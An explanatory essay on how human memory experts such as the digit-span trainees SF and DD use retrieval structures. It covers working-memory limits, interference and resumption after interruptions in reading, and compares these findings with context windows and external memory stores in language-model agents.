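# Retrieval structures in human experts as a guide to memory-augmented AI agents

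## Working memory in people and context windows in AI agents

Working memory holds the very small amount of information that a person can use immediately during a task, such as a phone number they have just read and are about to dial. Long-term memory holds far more, including knowledge and past events, but a person has to retrieve an item from it before using it. Some experts keep track of far more during a task than working memory could hold. According to both leading theories of how they do this, they store new information in long-term memory within seconds and retrieve it on demand. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists had assumed that people rely on working memory during a task because long-term memory is too slow.

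People who build AI agents face a similar problem. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading its situation, reasoning, and acting through software tools. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a task that lasts for days can produce more than that. Builders therefore give agents notes, files and databases to consult, and describe these in terms borrowed from psychology. How far those terms are justified depends on some details from both fields.

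### How much a person can hold in mind

"Short-term memory", "immediate memory" and "working memory" are overlapping names for the few recent events and thoughts that a person has ready for use. Researchers disagree on how the terms differ, as Nelson Cowan notes in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (2015). Older papers mostly use "short-term memory". "Working memory" became the usual term after Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch stressed in the 1970s that people also work on what they are holding. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the material lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless a person keeps repeating it silently, which psychologists call rehearsal.

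The clearest evidence that this store is separate from long-term memory comes from amnesia. *Atkinson and Shiffrin's (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory* (Wixted, 2023) describes patient EP, whose brain damage left him unable to form new conscious long-term memories. EP could easily repeat a list of four words. But after meeting the manager of the laboratory that studied him about 200 times, he didn't know her name or remember having seen her before.

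The best-known estimate of working memory's capacity is seven items, which George Miller proposed in his 1956 article on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". Adults can usually repeat about seven random digits or words, but they do so partly by rehearsing the start of the list while the rest is still coming in, and by grouping items, as most people do with phone numbers. In a January 2000 email, which Cowan reprints, Miller wrote that even in 1954 he had known of a span of only about four in tests of running memory, where the list stops without warning and the person reports the last few items. He thought people usually reached seven by combining the rehearsed start of the list with the end, which they could still hear as an echo.

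Measured capacity is smaller when people cannot rehearse. Chen and Cowan found that people prevented from rehearsing recalled about three units, whatever the length of the list and whether the units were single words or well-learned pairs of words, as *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes. *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, the British Psychological Society's account of a 2024 meeting on Cowan's work, gives the modern estimate as three to five items. What the limit consists of is still disputed, and *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* sets out two views. The first is that working memory has about four slots, and an item that doesn't get one is lost. The second is that there is no fixed number of items, but they all share a limited resource, so the person remembers each one less precisely as more are added. The dispute matters little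 for the study of expertise, because on either view an untrained person can accurately remember only a few unrelated items.

These counts are in chunks, familiar patterns that a person stores and recalls as single units. Cowan's example is the string FBICIAUSA, which is three chunks for a reader who knows the abbreviations and nine for one who doesn't. The knowledge that groups the letters is in long-term memory, so even a simple test of working memory draws on long-term memory as well. Chunking lets a person hold more items, but the number of chunks is still limited. For example, four chunks of four digits each fill working memory with sixteen digits.

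### Cues and interference

Long-term memory has no comparable limit, as far as anyone knows. The difficulty is retrieving what it holds. A retrieval cue is a piece of information that brings a stored item back to mind, such as the first line of a song or the question "where did you leave the keys?" *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* lists several properties of a good cue, including that the person can reliably produce it again at the moment of recall and that it is distinct from other cues. The more items share a cue, the smaller the chance of recalling any one of them. Psychologists call this cue overload, a principle that *Controlling unwanted memories* credits to Watkins and Watkins.

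Interference occurs when a person cannot retrieve an item because its cues also point to other items. For example, someone who uses the same car park every day may struggle to recall this morning's space because "Where is the car?" is also a cue for yesterday's.

Da Costa Pinto and Baddeley (1991), in *Where did you park your car?*, asked 80 members of a panel of research volunteers where they had parked on a visit two hours, a week or a month earlier. Recall was excellent, and it was as good after a month as after two hours. They then had 63 people come in twice, two weeks apart, and asked them to recall a parking place four weeks after either the first or the second visit. Both groups did worse than the earlier volunteers, and their memory declined with time. The earlier volunteers' recall had not declined over a month, so the competing visit seems the obvious cause, but da Costa Pinto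 and Baddeley concluded that elapsed time and competing memories both play a part.

In most memory experiments, researchers give each person several lists to learn and average the scores. Benton Underwood went back to such data and plotted recall against the number of lists that people had already learned. Recall was worse when people had learned more lists before, as *The focus of attention is similar to other memory systems* recounts.

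### Why long-term memory seemed unfit for a task in progress

To multiply 37 by 24 mentally, a person can multiply 37 by 20 to get 740, multiply 37 by 4 to get 148, and add the two to get 888. The person has to store the intermediate result, 740, for a few seconds and then recall it exactly.

The psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson (1980) note in *Skilled Memory* that until about 1980, theories of cognition generally placed such results in short-term memory. This was attractive because people can use what they are holding in mind without searching for it. Searching long-term memory takes time, uses mental capacity that the task needs, and brings up other memories that interfere. Hambrick (1998), summarising a 1995 paper by Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, reports that many theorists had concluded from a century of experiments that long-term memory was too slow and unreliable for both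 storage and retrieval.

Experiments did make long-term memory look too unreliable to hold intermediate results. Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, cites John Anderson's 1980 textbook, which described a study where people forgot half of a list of learned word pairs within 48 seconds. Nobody could do arithmetic if they forgot half their subtotals that quickly. Anderson allowed that people could sometimes keep material longer by elaborating on it, but only if they were willing to make inferences and risk mistakes. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, whose 1968 model is still the standard textbook account of memory, had argued in a passage Wixted quotes that material a person merely rehearses reaches long-term memory in a weak state, open to interference. Subtotals are especially prone to interference because every sum has one and much the same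 cue retrieves them all.

The evidence had a flaw, though. Delaney points out that researchers had used single items or unrelated pairs, whereas real tasks involve meaningful, connected material. Learners have very little to connect an arbitrary pair of words to. Some long-known facts were also hard to explain by short-term memory alone. Chase and Ericsson cite an 1899 finding that expert telegraphers could lag 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they were receiving, and 15 words is well beyond any estimate of short-term capacity for unrelated items. Shiffrin himself argued in 1976 that short-term memory holds too little to be useful in a complex task.

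Chase and Ericsson, in their skilled memory theory, and later Ericsson and Kintsch, in their theory of long-term working memory, proposed that practice within a domain can make long-term storage fast and reliable enough to use during a task. Delaney judged that by 2018 few authors would still call long-term memory slow and unreliable for meaningful, coherent material.

### Tokens, windows and stores

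A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, it learns the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it, $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. It generates text by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the end, and repeating. The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that the model can take in at one step. A mechanism called attention relates the tokens in the window to one another.

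Nothing in the context window carries over automatically from one call of the model to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models stateless for this reason. When a chatbot refers back to the start of a conversation, it is usually because the software around it has resent the earlier messages with the new one.

An agent adds software that calls the model repeatedly. Suppose the task is to fix a fault in a large program. The software places the instructions and a record of what has happened so far in the context window. The model reads this, reasons in text about what to try, and writes out an action, such as a command to run the tests. The software extracts the command, runs it, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. The record grows with each pass until it no longer fits in the window. The designer or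 the model then has to select what to drop, condense or store elsewhere.

The agent's knowledge is stored in three places. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold general knowledge such as the grammar of the programming language. They don't change during the task unless someone trains the model further, which Sumers and colleagues describe as a costly way to learn. The context window holds the error message from the last test run. An external store, a database or set of files outside the window, might hold a note from last Tuesday that a certain library breaks the build. The note remains after the window is cleared, but it can't affect the agent's next action until a search or file-reading command copies it back into the window.

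This is why the window is commonly compared to working memory and the store to long-term memory. The analogy has roots in Soar, a computer architecture for intelligent behaviour from the 1980s, which has a working memory for current perceptions, goals and intermediate results, and separate long-term memories for rules, facts and past episodes. Soar's designers built on psychological theories, including Atkinson and Shiffrin's, and Sumers and colleagues later applied the scheme to language agents.

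"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" defines working memory more carefully than the popular comparison, which equates it with the context window. In the paper, working memory is everything the surrounding program keeps active from one cycle to the next, and only a selection of it goes into the window at each call. The weights are arguably long-term memory too, since a model can recognise "FBI" without looking anything up. An agent with weights and a window but no external store is much like the amnesic patient EP, in that it can handle what is in front of it but retains nothing new afterwards. An agent with a store depends, much as a person does, on retrieving the right item at the right time. A query that matches forty notes makes this harder, as does a cue that a person associates with many memories.

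The analogy is weakest on size. A context window can now hold a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words of English, which is longer than *War and Peace*. A person can hold three to five chunks in working memory. These figures cannot be compared directly, because a chunk can be anything from a digit to a familiar phrase while a token is always a short piece of text, but the gap is still very large. Someone who wants to keep ten subtotals in mind has little choice but to find a way of using long-term memory, whereas an agent can leave ten thousand in its window. Human experts developed their methods under a limit that many agents do not face. An agent may still fail to pick out the right subtotal from ten thousand, and research on interference in human memory may be a better guide to that problem than research on capacity.

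So what expert memory suggests for building agents is an open question. Experts choose retrieval cues when they store information, based on how they expect to use it later. Sumers and colleagues found in 2023 that designers usually gave language agents a fixed retrieval procedure, and the researchers knew of no recent agent that learned to improve its own. Another open question is whether autonomous agents are held back by difficulty keeping goals, facts and plans consistent over thousands of steps. If so, this weakness also limits any agent that might do serious harm on its own, and better memory would remove some of that protection.

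## How digit-span experts build a retrieval structure

In a digit-span test, an experimenter reads out random digits at one per second and the listener repeats them in order. The span is the longest list that the listener gets right about half the time. In the late 1970s Chase and Ericsson began giving this test to an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, and continued for more than two years. Earlier researchers had mostly studied people who were already experts, which made it hard to separate the effects of practice from those of talent. This student had an ordinary memory and average test scores, and he was a serious long-distance runner.

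Steve Faloon, whom the research papers call SF, did no better than anyone else in the first week. According to Ericsson's account in Nautilus, *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, SF said on the fourth day that he seemed to have a limit "somewhere around eight or nine digits". The next day he repeated a list of 11 and, for the first time, reported turning the digits into something meaningful. A second volunteer had matched SF for those first four days but never found such a method, and quit after a couple of weeks with little improvement.

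SF could reliably repeat 20 digits by about his 60th session and 40 after a little over 100. When Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) first reported the case in *Science*, his span had grown from 7 to 79 digits in more than 230 hours of practice. It reached 82 before the study ended. *Effects of 30 Years of Disuse on Exceptional Memory Performance* (Yoon, Ericsson and Donatelli, 2018) reports that a second runner, Dario Donatelli, known as DD, went from 8 digits to 104 in around 800 hours.

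### Turning digits into running times

SF knew good and bad running times for every distance from the half mile to the marathon. When he heard 3, 4, 9, 2, he remembered the four digits as a single chunk, 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was close to the world record for the mile. He started with groups of three digits, and by the 20th session he could treat groups of four the same way.

Some groups of digits, such as 896, cannot be running times because the seconds would exceed 59. From about the 60th session, SF turned these into ages or dates, so 896 became a very old man of 89.6 and 1943 became "near the end of World War II". After 100 sessions, he was coding 95% of the digits he heard. About two thirds of the coded digits became running times and a quarter became ages.

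Chase and Ericsson tested whether he needed the codes by changing the lists. One day, before he had started using ages, they gave him only groups that could not be running times. His span fell by about 20%, and it would probably have fallen further if he had not adapted halfway through the session. He turned 564 into a mile run in 6:04 and remembered that he had altered it, and he began dividing 13-digit lists differently so that more of the groups made valid times. A few days later they gave him lists made up entirely of running times, and his span rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5.

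Running times alone cannot explain how SF recalled the exact digits, because "near-world-record mile" fits several different times. In *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, Ericsson (1988) describes an experiment in which five elite and four recreational runners described 40 four-digit strings as running times, with ten seconds for each. They then heard their own descriptions and tried to recall the digits. The elite runners did better than the recreational runners on the first two digits, but neither group did significantly better than guessing on the last two.

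SF and the other trained subjects must therefore have stored something more. NB, a sprinter who reached a span of over 20 digits, reported noticing repeated digits within a group, as in 2942, and runs such as the 2 and 3 in 2398. She also compared neighbouring groups, remembering, for example, that the second of two times for the same distance was slower. SF made similar comparisons. If he heard two near-record mile times, he stored the second as a tenth of a second faster than the first, which let him tell them apart.

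### Keeping the groups in order

Chunking alone would have limited SF to around 16 digits. By the time he reached 80 digits, he was dividing a list into about 22 groups, and he needed a way to recall the codes for those groups in order without holding them in mind.

He used a retrieval structure, a stable, practised set of cues that a person attaches to new items when studying them and regenerates when recalling them. The best-known example is the method of loci, which dates from antiquity. Someone using it first learns a fixed route, such as one through their own house. To remember a shopping list, they might picture a loaf wedged in the front door, stamps stuck to the hall mirror and a fish asleep on the stairs. Later they mentally walk the route, and each place reminds them of its picture. They can also start from the end of the route, or go straight to the stairs and name the third item.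 Ericsson mentions a Japanese professional mnemonist of the 1930s, Isahara, whose route had about 400 places, including a brook near his home.

The method of loci is too slow for a digit-span test, because each image takes at least three seconds to form by Chase and Ericsson's estimate. SF instead linked each group of digits to a position in an outline, such as "the second group in the first set of fours", and he extended the outline as his lists grew. In the first 30 sessions he learned to code three groups of four digits and silently rehearse the last six, which gave him a span of 18 digits. Beyond three or four coded groups he began to mix up their order, and his progress stalled. On day 32 he started collecting the groups into larger sets, which worked until each set held more than four groups, when he stalled again. On day 96 he tried, without success, to use the middle one of five groups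 as a peg for the others. On day 109 he added a third level by dividing the sets into smaller ones, and his span began to grow again.

### A list of thirty digits, step by step

At around the hundredth session, SF divided a 30-digit list into four groups of four, three groups of three, and five digits that he rehearsed. Suppose the list is 349294621943578241889682670315. This list is invented, but SF used the codes in the table.

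| Position in the structure | Digits | Code |
|---|---|---|
| First set, first group | 3492 | A mile in 3:49.2, near the world record |
| First set, second group | 9462 | Two miles in 9:46.2 |
| First set, third group | 1943 | The year, near the end of World War II |
| First set, fourth group | 5782 | Two people, aged 57 and 82 |
| Second set, first group | 418 | A mile in 4:18 |
| Second set, second group | 896 | A very old man, aged 89.6 |
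| Second set, third group | 826 | Two miles in 8:26 |
| End of the list | 70315 | None: he repeats the digits silently |

SF decides on the left-hand column before he hears the first digit. While the experimenter reads the second group, 9, 4, 6, 2, he is still matching 3492 to a mile time and connecting that time with the first position. He holds the new digits in short-term memory as sounds. When Chase and Ericsson stopped him at random moments and asked what was in his mind, he was four to seven seconds behind the experimenter. He had in mind only the latest one to three digits, the group before them, and whatever that group had made him think of.

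After the last digit he usually waited between 30 seconds and two minutes before answering, while he went back over the list one set at a time, starting with the last. To begin his answer, he thought of the first position, which brought back the record mile, and that brought back 3492. He said the digits of a group quickly, at about three per second, and paused for about two seconds before the next group. At the end of a set his voice fell and the pause was usually longer.

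In further tests on lists with the same layout, the experimenters asked him a question about each list instead of having him repeat it.

| Question | Average time to answer |
|---|---|
| Here is a group. Where was it in the list? | 1.2 seconds |
| Here is a group without its last digit. What is missing? | 1.8 seconds |
| Which group came before or after this one, in the same set? | 4.4 seconds |
| Which group was in this position? | Almost 7 seconds |
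| Which group came before or after this one, across a boundary between sets? | 10.1 seconds |

The last row is good evidence that the sets were real, because SF took longer to cross from the first set to the second than to move within a set. He would not have done so if he had memorised the list as a simple chain. He also got from a group to its position much faster than from the position to the group. Ericsson concedes that this does not fit well with the simplest version of the theory, in which each position is directly linked to its digits. SF may have had to do some extra searching to get from a position to its group, perhaps using the relations he noticed between groups.

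### Skilled memory theory and its evidence

Chase and Ericsson generalised their findings from SF into a theory they called skilled memory theory, which has three principles. First, experts store new information by relating it to things they already know (meaningful encoding). Second, they attach cues from a retrieval structure to the information and use the same cues to get it back. Third, practice speeds up storage and retrieval until using long-term memory takes little more time than using short-term memory.

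All this assumes that SF's digits were in long-term memory. The simplest evidence is what he remembered at the end of a session. In his first weeks he could recall almost nothing from the past hour. After two years he could recall over 90% of the session's 200 to 300 digits. His codes had lasted the hour, since he went through the digits by type of race, from the shortest to the longest, and by time within each race. But he usually couldn't say which group had followed which.

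The experimenters also tried to clear SF's short-term memory by having him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a list and repeating it. He forgot little except the last group, which he was still rehearsing. Copying and rotating shapes for the same 20 seconds had no effect. His performance dropped by 35% when he had to repeat a random letter aloud after each group while the list was still being presented. He seems to have needed short-term memory to form a code but not to keep it.

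The third principle explains why he went on improving. Chase and Ericsson found that he had settled on nearly all his codes and the main features of his structure within 100 hours, yet his span continued to rise through 250 hours. On some days they let him call up the digits on a screen by pressing a button. He pressed quickly within each group and paused between groups. Over two years the pauses became much shorter, and some eventually lasted less than a second. In the early sessions he had also needed more time per group for long lists than for short ones, but that difference almost disappeared. When the digits came at three per second, however, his span fell back to eight or nine throughout the first year and a half.

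*Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports a similar result from an independent training study. Two people learned ready-made codes and the method of loci, and only their speed of storing and retrieving needed long practice. After 86 sessions, one of them could repeat 90 digits presented at one per second, though the experimenters chose digits that fitted the dates this person knew. The other reached 80, but had five seconds for each digit.

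Later memorists have recalled far more digits than SF and DD. Ericsson, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist*, studied Feng Wang, who had won the World Memory Championship by recalling 300 digits read at one per second. He recalled 200 in the laboratory. They attribute his advantage to well-known memory techniques and training focused on speed. By contrast, Chao Lu memorised 67,890 decimals of pi, but *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits* (2009) reports that his digit span was normal. He had spent thousands of hours memorising at his own pace.

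### Using the same cues again

A retrieval structure is vulnerable to interference. SF reused the same positions for every list, so by the tenth list of the day, the position "first set, first group" had pointed to ten different groups of digits.

The interference was mild. SF and DD both became less likely to repeat a list perfectly as a session went on, though they still made few errors. In a harder test, DD heard two lists of equal length, one after the other, and had to recall the second before the first. His error rate ranged from almost zero to 30%, which Ericsson calls surprisingly low by the standards of traditional interference theory.

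The mistakes also suggest that recall failed when SF and DD lost the connection between digits and their position. SF sometimes swapped two groups within a set, or gave the group that had been in the same position on the previous list. Hambrick (1998), summarising Chase and Ericsson's 1982 chapter, adds that at the end of the session SF and DD were best at recalling the digits that had given them most trouble earlier, so they must have stored those digits.

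Nobody has fully explained how the reuse works. Chase and Ericsson speculated that the newest group overwrites the old one, is marked as recent, or is stronger. Delaney thinks a position identifies a group only in combination with other cues, such as how recent the memory is. This fits the theory's claim that a retrieval structure is a set of cues. A rival computer model of DD treats it instead as a row of slots to be filled.

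### Letters, symbols and dinner orders

After three months of practice with digits, SF took the same test with consonants, and his span was about six. He had no codes for consonants, and the retrieval structure was useless without them. In *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, Gobet (2000), a critic of Ericsson's later work, accepts the evidence on SF and DD but stresses how narrow the skill is. When items arrive quickly, a retrieval structure typically works for only one kind of material, and the person must have it ready before the first item.

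Rajan Mahadevan had recited pi to more than 31,000 decimal places, and researchers disagreed about how he did it. *Rajan* (Thompson, Frieman and colleagues, 1991) found that he used a retrieval structure and became faster with practice, as skilled memory theory predicts, but that he did not connect the digits with prior knowledge. In 1993, Thompson and two colleagues proposed that he had been born with a superior memory for digits and letters. *Uncovering the structure of a memorist's superior 'basic' memory capacity* (Ericsson, Delaney and colleagues, 2004) repeated the main findings but traced his memory for digits to techniques he had learned over nearly a thousand hours of practice.

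In the same project, Rajan memorised lists made from ten arbitrary symbols, such as @ and #. Delaney recounts that Rajan's existing skill didn't help until he had practised turning each symbol into a digit quickly. After only eight sessions, his span was 26 symbols. If he had been born with a capacity for holding items of any kind, he would not have needed to translate the symbols, though this result alone can't rule out that he had some gift for numbers.

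A waiter known as JC developed the same kind of skill through ordinary work. He could remember up to 20 complete dinner orders without writing anything down, while answering questions about the menu. Ericsson and Peter Polson studied him for two years using a laboratory version of the job. Cards with pictures of faces stood for customers. Each order combined one of eight meat dishes, one of five degrees of cooking, one of five salad dressings and one of three starches, for a total of 600 possible orders.

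JC did not remember the orders customer by customer. He split up each one as he heard it and stored the parts by category, with a different method for each:

- He made the initials of the dressings into a word, so that blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, and thousand island became BOOT.
- He remembered the starches as a pattern. Potato, rice, rice, potato was "abba".
- He numbered the degrees of cooking from rare to well done and pictured how they rose and fell around the table, as in 1241.
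- He associated each meat dish mainly with where the customer was sitting.

At recall, he went clockwise round the table once for each category, starting with dressings. He split a table of eight into two groups of four, and four was also the limit SF had reached with his sets.

Ericsson and Polson then had the customers order in a random sequence. JC was just as accurate, and he took longer only at tables of eight, where he had to keep track of two unfinished groups at once. So he didn't need to know which customer would speak next, as long as he knew where each item would belong.

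The experimenters then replaced the degrees of cooking with lengths of time from a second to a week, the dressings with five flowers that had different initials, the starches with three metals, and the meat with eight animals. After two or three sessions, JC was almost as good with these lists as with dinner orders, and he studied and recalled them in the same way. But when the experimenters designed categories that didn't suit his methods, he did much worse. JC's skill was broader than SF's seemed to be, but it depended on the form of the material. He could use anything that had initials to spell with, an order to number, or few enough options to make a pattern.

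Champion memorisers seem to have an even wider range. The Association for Psychological Science's *Extreme Memory* describes a comparison of seven memory athletes with 15 college students. The athletes recalled about 70 of 100 words and the students about 10. The athletes also did very well on tests that mix remembering with other work, such as judging whether sums are correct, which are meant to measure control of attention as well as memory. Training may have improved the athletes' working memory in general, people with unusually good attention may be more likely to become memory champions, or the athletes may have found a way to use their techniques on the new tests. Comparing existing experts with students can't show which explanation is right, which is why Chase and Ericsson chose to start with a beginner.

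### DD thirty years later

Yoon, Ericsson and Donatelli tested DD again after about 30 years in which he had hardly practised. *Effects of 30 Years of Disuse on Exceptional Memory Performance* reports that his span had fallen from 104 digits to 10 on the first day, then rose to 19 over the next three days. If the original practice had enlarged his short-term memory, the gain had not lasted. But he was not a beginner again, since SF had needed dozens of sessions to reach about 20 digits. Age also slows the formation of new memories, so disuse probably caused only part of DD's drop to 10 digits.

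### What made the cues work

One of Chase and Ericsson's volunteers had only half of SF's method. She practised for about 100 hours and invented excellent codes based on dates and times of day, turning 9365342, for example, into 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. Her progress matched SF's until she reached about 18 digits, where she stayed for several weeks before losing interest. SF chose his grouping before each list began and tried never to depart from it, while she grouped the digits in whatever way occurred to her as she heard them. She had the codes in long-term memory but no prepared positions to attach them to, and she could keep only about four of them in order. She is a single case, and her motivation was fading, but her limit was almost exactly where SF had stalled before he added a second level to his structure.

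Retrieval cues must be distinctive as well as fixed in advance. Ordinary people in digit-span tests often notice patterns such as "all odd" or "going up". Chase and Ericsson point out that these work once or twice and then fail through cue overload, because several items share the same cue. Georg Elias Müller's subject Rückle, a mathematics professor with a remarkable memory for numbers, used facts that applied to almost no other number. He remembered 451697 by noting that 451 is 11 × 41 and 697 is 17 × 41. Chao Lu, the memoriser of pi, turned digits into stories. Hu and Ericsson (2012), in *Memorization and recall of very long lists*, designed three experiments to make those stories less distinctive, and found that he changed his encoding to reduce the interference. SF's positions were unique only within a list, so groups from earlier lists occasionally turned up in his answers for new ones.

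The person must also be able to produce the cue again without help. Someone who hears 80 digits and has no structure can only ask something like "What numbers did I hear just now?", which is a poor cue for any particular digit and doesn't indicate the order. SF could always produce "first set, first group" because he used it every time. For the same reason, he had to know beforehand what he would be asked to do with the digits. Chase and Ericsson concluded that skilled memory is possible only when people can anticipate, while storing something, how they will need to retrieve it. This is easy in a digit-span test because the task is always to repeat the whole list in order.

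## How readers resume after an interruption

Someone reading a novel can't prepare retrieval cues in advance as SF did, because they don't know what they will need to remember. Yet they can stop to answer the phone and, on returning to the novel, still know whose house the characters are in and why they are arguing. If everything they needed were in a short-lived store, the phone call would erase it. In their 1995 theory of long-term working memory, Ericsson and Kintsch tried to explain why it doesn't.

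### Stable states and the cues that lead back to them

Ericsson and Kintsch describe thinking as a sequence of stable states, each the end product of faster, lower-level processing. For example, a reader recognises letters and words and works out the grammar, and the end product is an understanding of the sentence. In their 1995 theory, as Hambrick summarises it, people doing a skilled activity store many of these end products in long-term memory as they go, so short-term memory has to hold only a few cues for retrieving them. On the traditional view, end products are available only while they are active in short-term memory.

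The theory applies only to activities that a person has practised. In *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson treat reading as one of these, a very common kind of expert performance.

Suppose a story includes the sentence "Anna hid the letters in the boathouse." The reader links the letters, Anna and the boathouse to one another and to what the story has already said about them, and adds background knowledge, such as that water ruins paper. Psychologists call the resulting picture of events a situation model. Two pages later the reader reads "That night the storm tore the roof off the boathouse." The word "boathouse" is a cue for the earlier sentence, and the reader realises that the letters are getting wet.

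Readers don't have to plan retrieval cues, because the links they form to understand a story later serve for retrieval. According to Ericsson and Kintsch, a reader can directly retrieve only recent material and ideas central to the text. As evidence, they cite experiments in which people recognised central ideas faster than superfluous ones.

This is a looser retrieval structure than SF's, because a reader builds a new one for each text. Gobet has objected that the term covers several different things. The reader's version does have an advantage, because cues from the content of one story should be more distinctive than positions that SF reused all day.

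### Interrupting people after every sentence

In the 1980s, the psychologist Murray Glanzer and his colleagues had people read paragraphs one sentence at a time, pressing a key to bring up the next. In some paragraphs, the readers had to do arithmetic, count, or read something unrelated between sentences. After these interruptions, they took about 300 to 400 milliseconds longer to read the next sentence, but they answered questions about the paragraph just as well. Harder interruptions caused longer delays. *The Puzzle of Resumption During Interrupted Narrative Reading* (Zermiani, 2025) reports a delay of about 350 milliseconds after 10-second interruptions and about 1.5 seconds after 30 seconds of a digit-recall task.

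McNamara and Kintsch (1996), in *Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, repeated the experiment with 72 students and tried to make recovery harder. Half the students read about familiar subjects, such as body fat, and half about unfamiliar ones, such as Fourier transformations. The interruption was either an unrelated sentence to read aloud or an arithmetic problem. It came either after each sentence or between a subject and its verb. For comparison, the students also read some paragraphs straight through and did all the interrupting tasks at the end. After each paragraph and its tasks, they wrote down everything they could remember.

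| Text and interrupting task | Extra reading time per sentence, interrupted at the end | Extra reading time per sentence, interrupted in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text, unrelated sentence | 410 ms | 543 ms |
| Familiar text, arithmetic | 1,000 ms | 1,132 ms |
| Unfamiliar text, unrelated sentence | 249 ms | 1,262 ms |
| Unfamiliar text, arithmetic | 859 ms | 1,784 ms |

The interruptions did not affect how much the students remembered. They recalled 23% of the ideas in paragraphs they had read straight through and 24% in each kind of interrupted paragraph.

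When a student reads an unrelated sentence aloud, that sentence takes over short-term memory, and the earlier text is no longer on the screen. If the students had kept their understanding of the paragraph only in short-term memory, they would have lost it, and extra time wouldn't have brought it back. They did recover it, so they must have stored it outside short-term memory, which points to long-term memory.

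McNamara and Kintsch also interpret the length of the delay as the time needed to retrieve something from long-term memory. This takes about 400 ms when a suitable cue is already in mind, which matches the 410 ms for familiar text. Without such a cue it takes one to two seconds, close to the delays for unfamiliar sentences interrupted halfway. Half a sentence about Fourier transformations gives a newcomer little to connect with what came before, so they have to search their memory.

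Glanzer instead proposed that readers keep a word-for-word trace of the text and return to it after an interruption. McNamara and Kintsch reply that such a trace should be equally available whether or not the reader knows the subject, yet mid-sentence interruptions slowed readers more when the text was unfamiliar.

The timing is weaker evidence than the recall scores. Arithmetic added a full second even when the text was familiar and the interruption came between sentences. McNamara and Kintsch suggest that switching from arithmetic to reading takes a fixed amount of time. If so, some of the 410 ms delay may also be switching time, and the delay may not measure just one retrieval. The recall scores are limited too, because students remembered only 16% of the unfamiliar texts overall, which left little room for interruptions to lower recall.

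### Which cues bring a text back

If readers resume by retrieving what they have stored, a good cue should help them. Zermiani's review reports that readers resume faster when they can reread the last sentence before the interruption or when they get a reminder of the topic. A picture of the scene also helped, but only slow readers.

Bellissens and Denhière (2004), in *Retrieval Structure Construction During Reading*, tested whether the best cue is one that matches how the reader has organised the text. They gave 64 students short texts about machines. In one, they read that an elevator has a sliding door to protect its users, is mainly used to reach the floors of a building, and has a solid winch to control the rise of the cabin. After an unrelated story interrupted them, they returned to the text and saw a reminder sentence, followed by "This component thus contributes to the utility of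 the elevator."

Some students got a reminder that mentioned both components, the door and the winch. Others got one that mentioned the elevator's purpose and the winch. Both reminders repeated facts from the text, but Bellissens and Denhière expected the one about components to work better because they thought readers would have combined the sentences about the door and the winch into a general idea, "the elevator has components", and stored both facts under it. The students did read the next sentence faster after the reminder about components, in 3,869 ms compared with 4,437 ms.

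The experimenters ran a version without the first part of the text to check whether the reminder about components was just a better introduction to a sentence about a component. The difference disappeared, so the reminder helped only readers who had something stored for it to bring back. But it did not help them answer a question about the text more accurately. Bellissens and Denhière also can't tell whether readers form the general idea while reading or only when the reminder prompts them.

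People may not know which cues help them most. In the pilot studies for *Mitigating the Effects of Reading Interruptions by Providing Reviews and Previews* (2021), readers returning from an interruption preferred a summary of what they had already read, but a summary of what came next improved their comprehension more.

### Questions that one sentence cannot answer

Ericsson and Kintsch claimed, based on Glanzer's work, that "reading can be completely disrupted for over 30 s with no observable impairment" of later comprehension. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, suspected that the tests had been too easy. For example, one of Glanzer's questions asked for an ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter, and readers could answer "hydrogen" if they remembered a single line of the text.

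Independent evidence shows that simple tests can miss a failure of understanding. A reader can recognise the sentences "Sarah took the aspirins" and "Her pain went away" without having worked out that the aspirin relieved the pain. *A memory-retrieval view of discourse representation* (Long, Johns and Jonathan, 2011) describes earlier studies in which people who knew a lot about *Star Trek* and people who knew little were equally good at recognising sentences from *Star Trek* stories. But the knowledgeable readers had more specific memories of reading the sentences, which Long and colleagues take as a sign that they had connected the ideas.

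Foroughi and colleagues had 24 students each read four passages from the SAT, an American college admission test, and answer questions about such things as the theme and the writer's attitude. In two of the passages, the students did 15 seconds of arithmetic between paragraphs. They averaged 10.8 of 16 questions right without interruptions and 9.0 with them, and no student did better when interrupted. In a second experiment, interruptions reduced scores on comprehension questions from 5.4 to 4.4 out of 8, but scores for recognising stated facts stayed at 6.5.

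These interruptions were half as long as the 30 seconds that Ericsson and Kintsch had called harmless, so their claim is wrong as worded. Foroughi and colleagues go further and conclude that readers need the temporary contents of working memory to understand a text.

In their third experiment, the screen went blank for 15 seconds before each bout of arithmetic, and the harm disappeared. Students scored 5.6 both with this pause and without any interruption. What they had understood by the end of the pause survived 15 seconds of arithmetic, so it was presumably already in long-term memory. Readers may need working memory to connect the ideas in a paragraph but not to keep the result, much as SF needed short-term memory to form a code but not to keep it. This is consistent with a 2006 experiment by Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, in which interruptions impaired recognition of a text only when subjects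 had to read very fast.

Foroughi and colleagues also mention that students may have used the pause to make a mental bookmark. This idea comes from a rival theory, memory for goals, in which a person's intention to continue a task fades during an interruption and the person has to revive it afterwards. A few seconds' warning gives the person time to strengthen that intention or to note what they were about to do.

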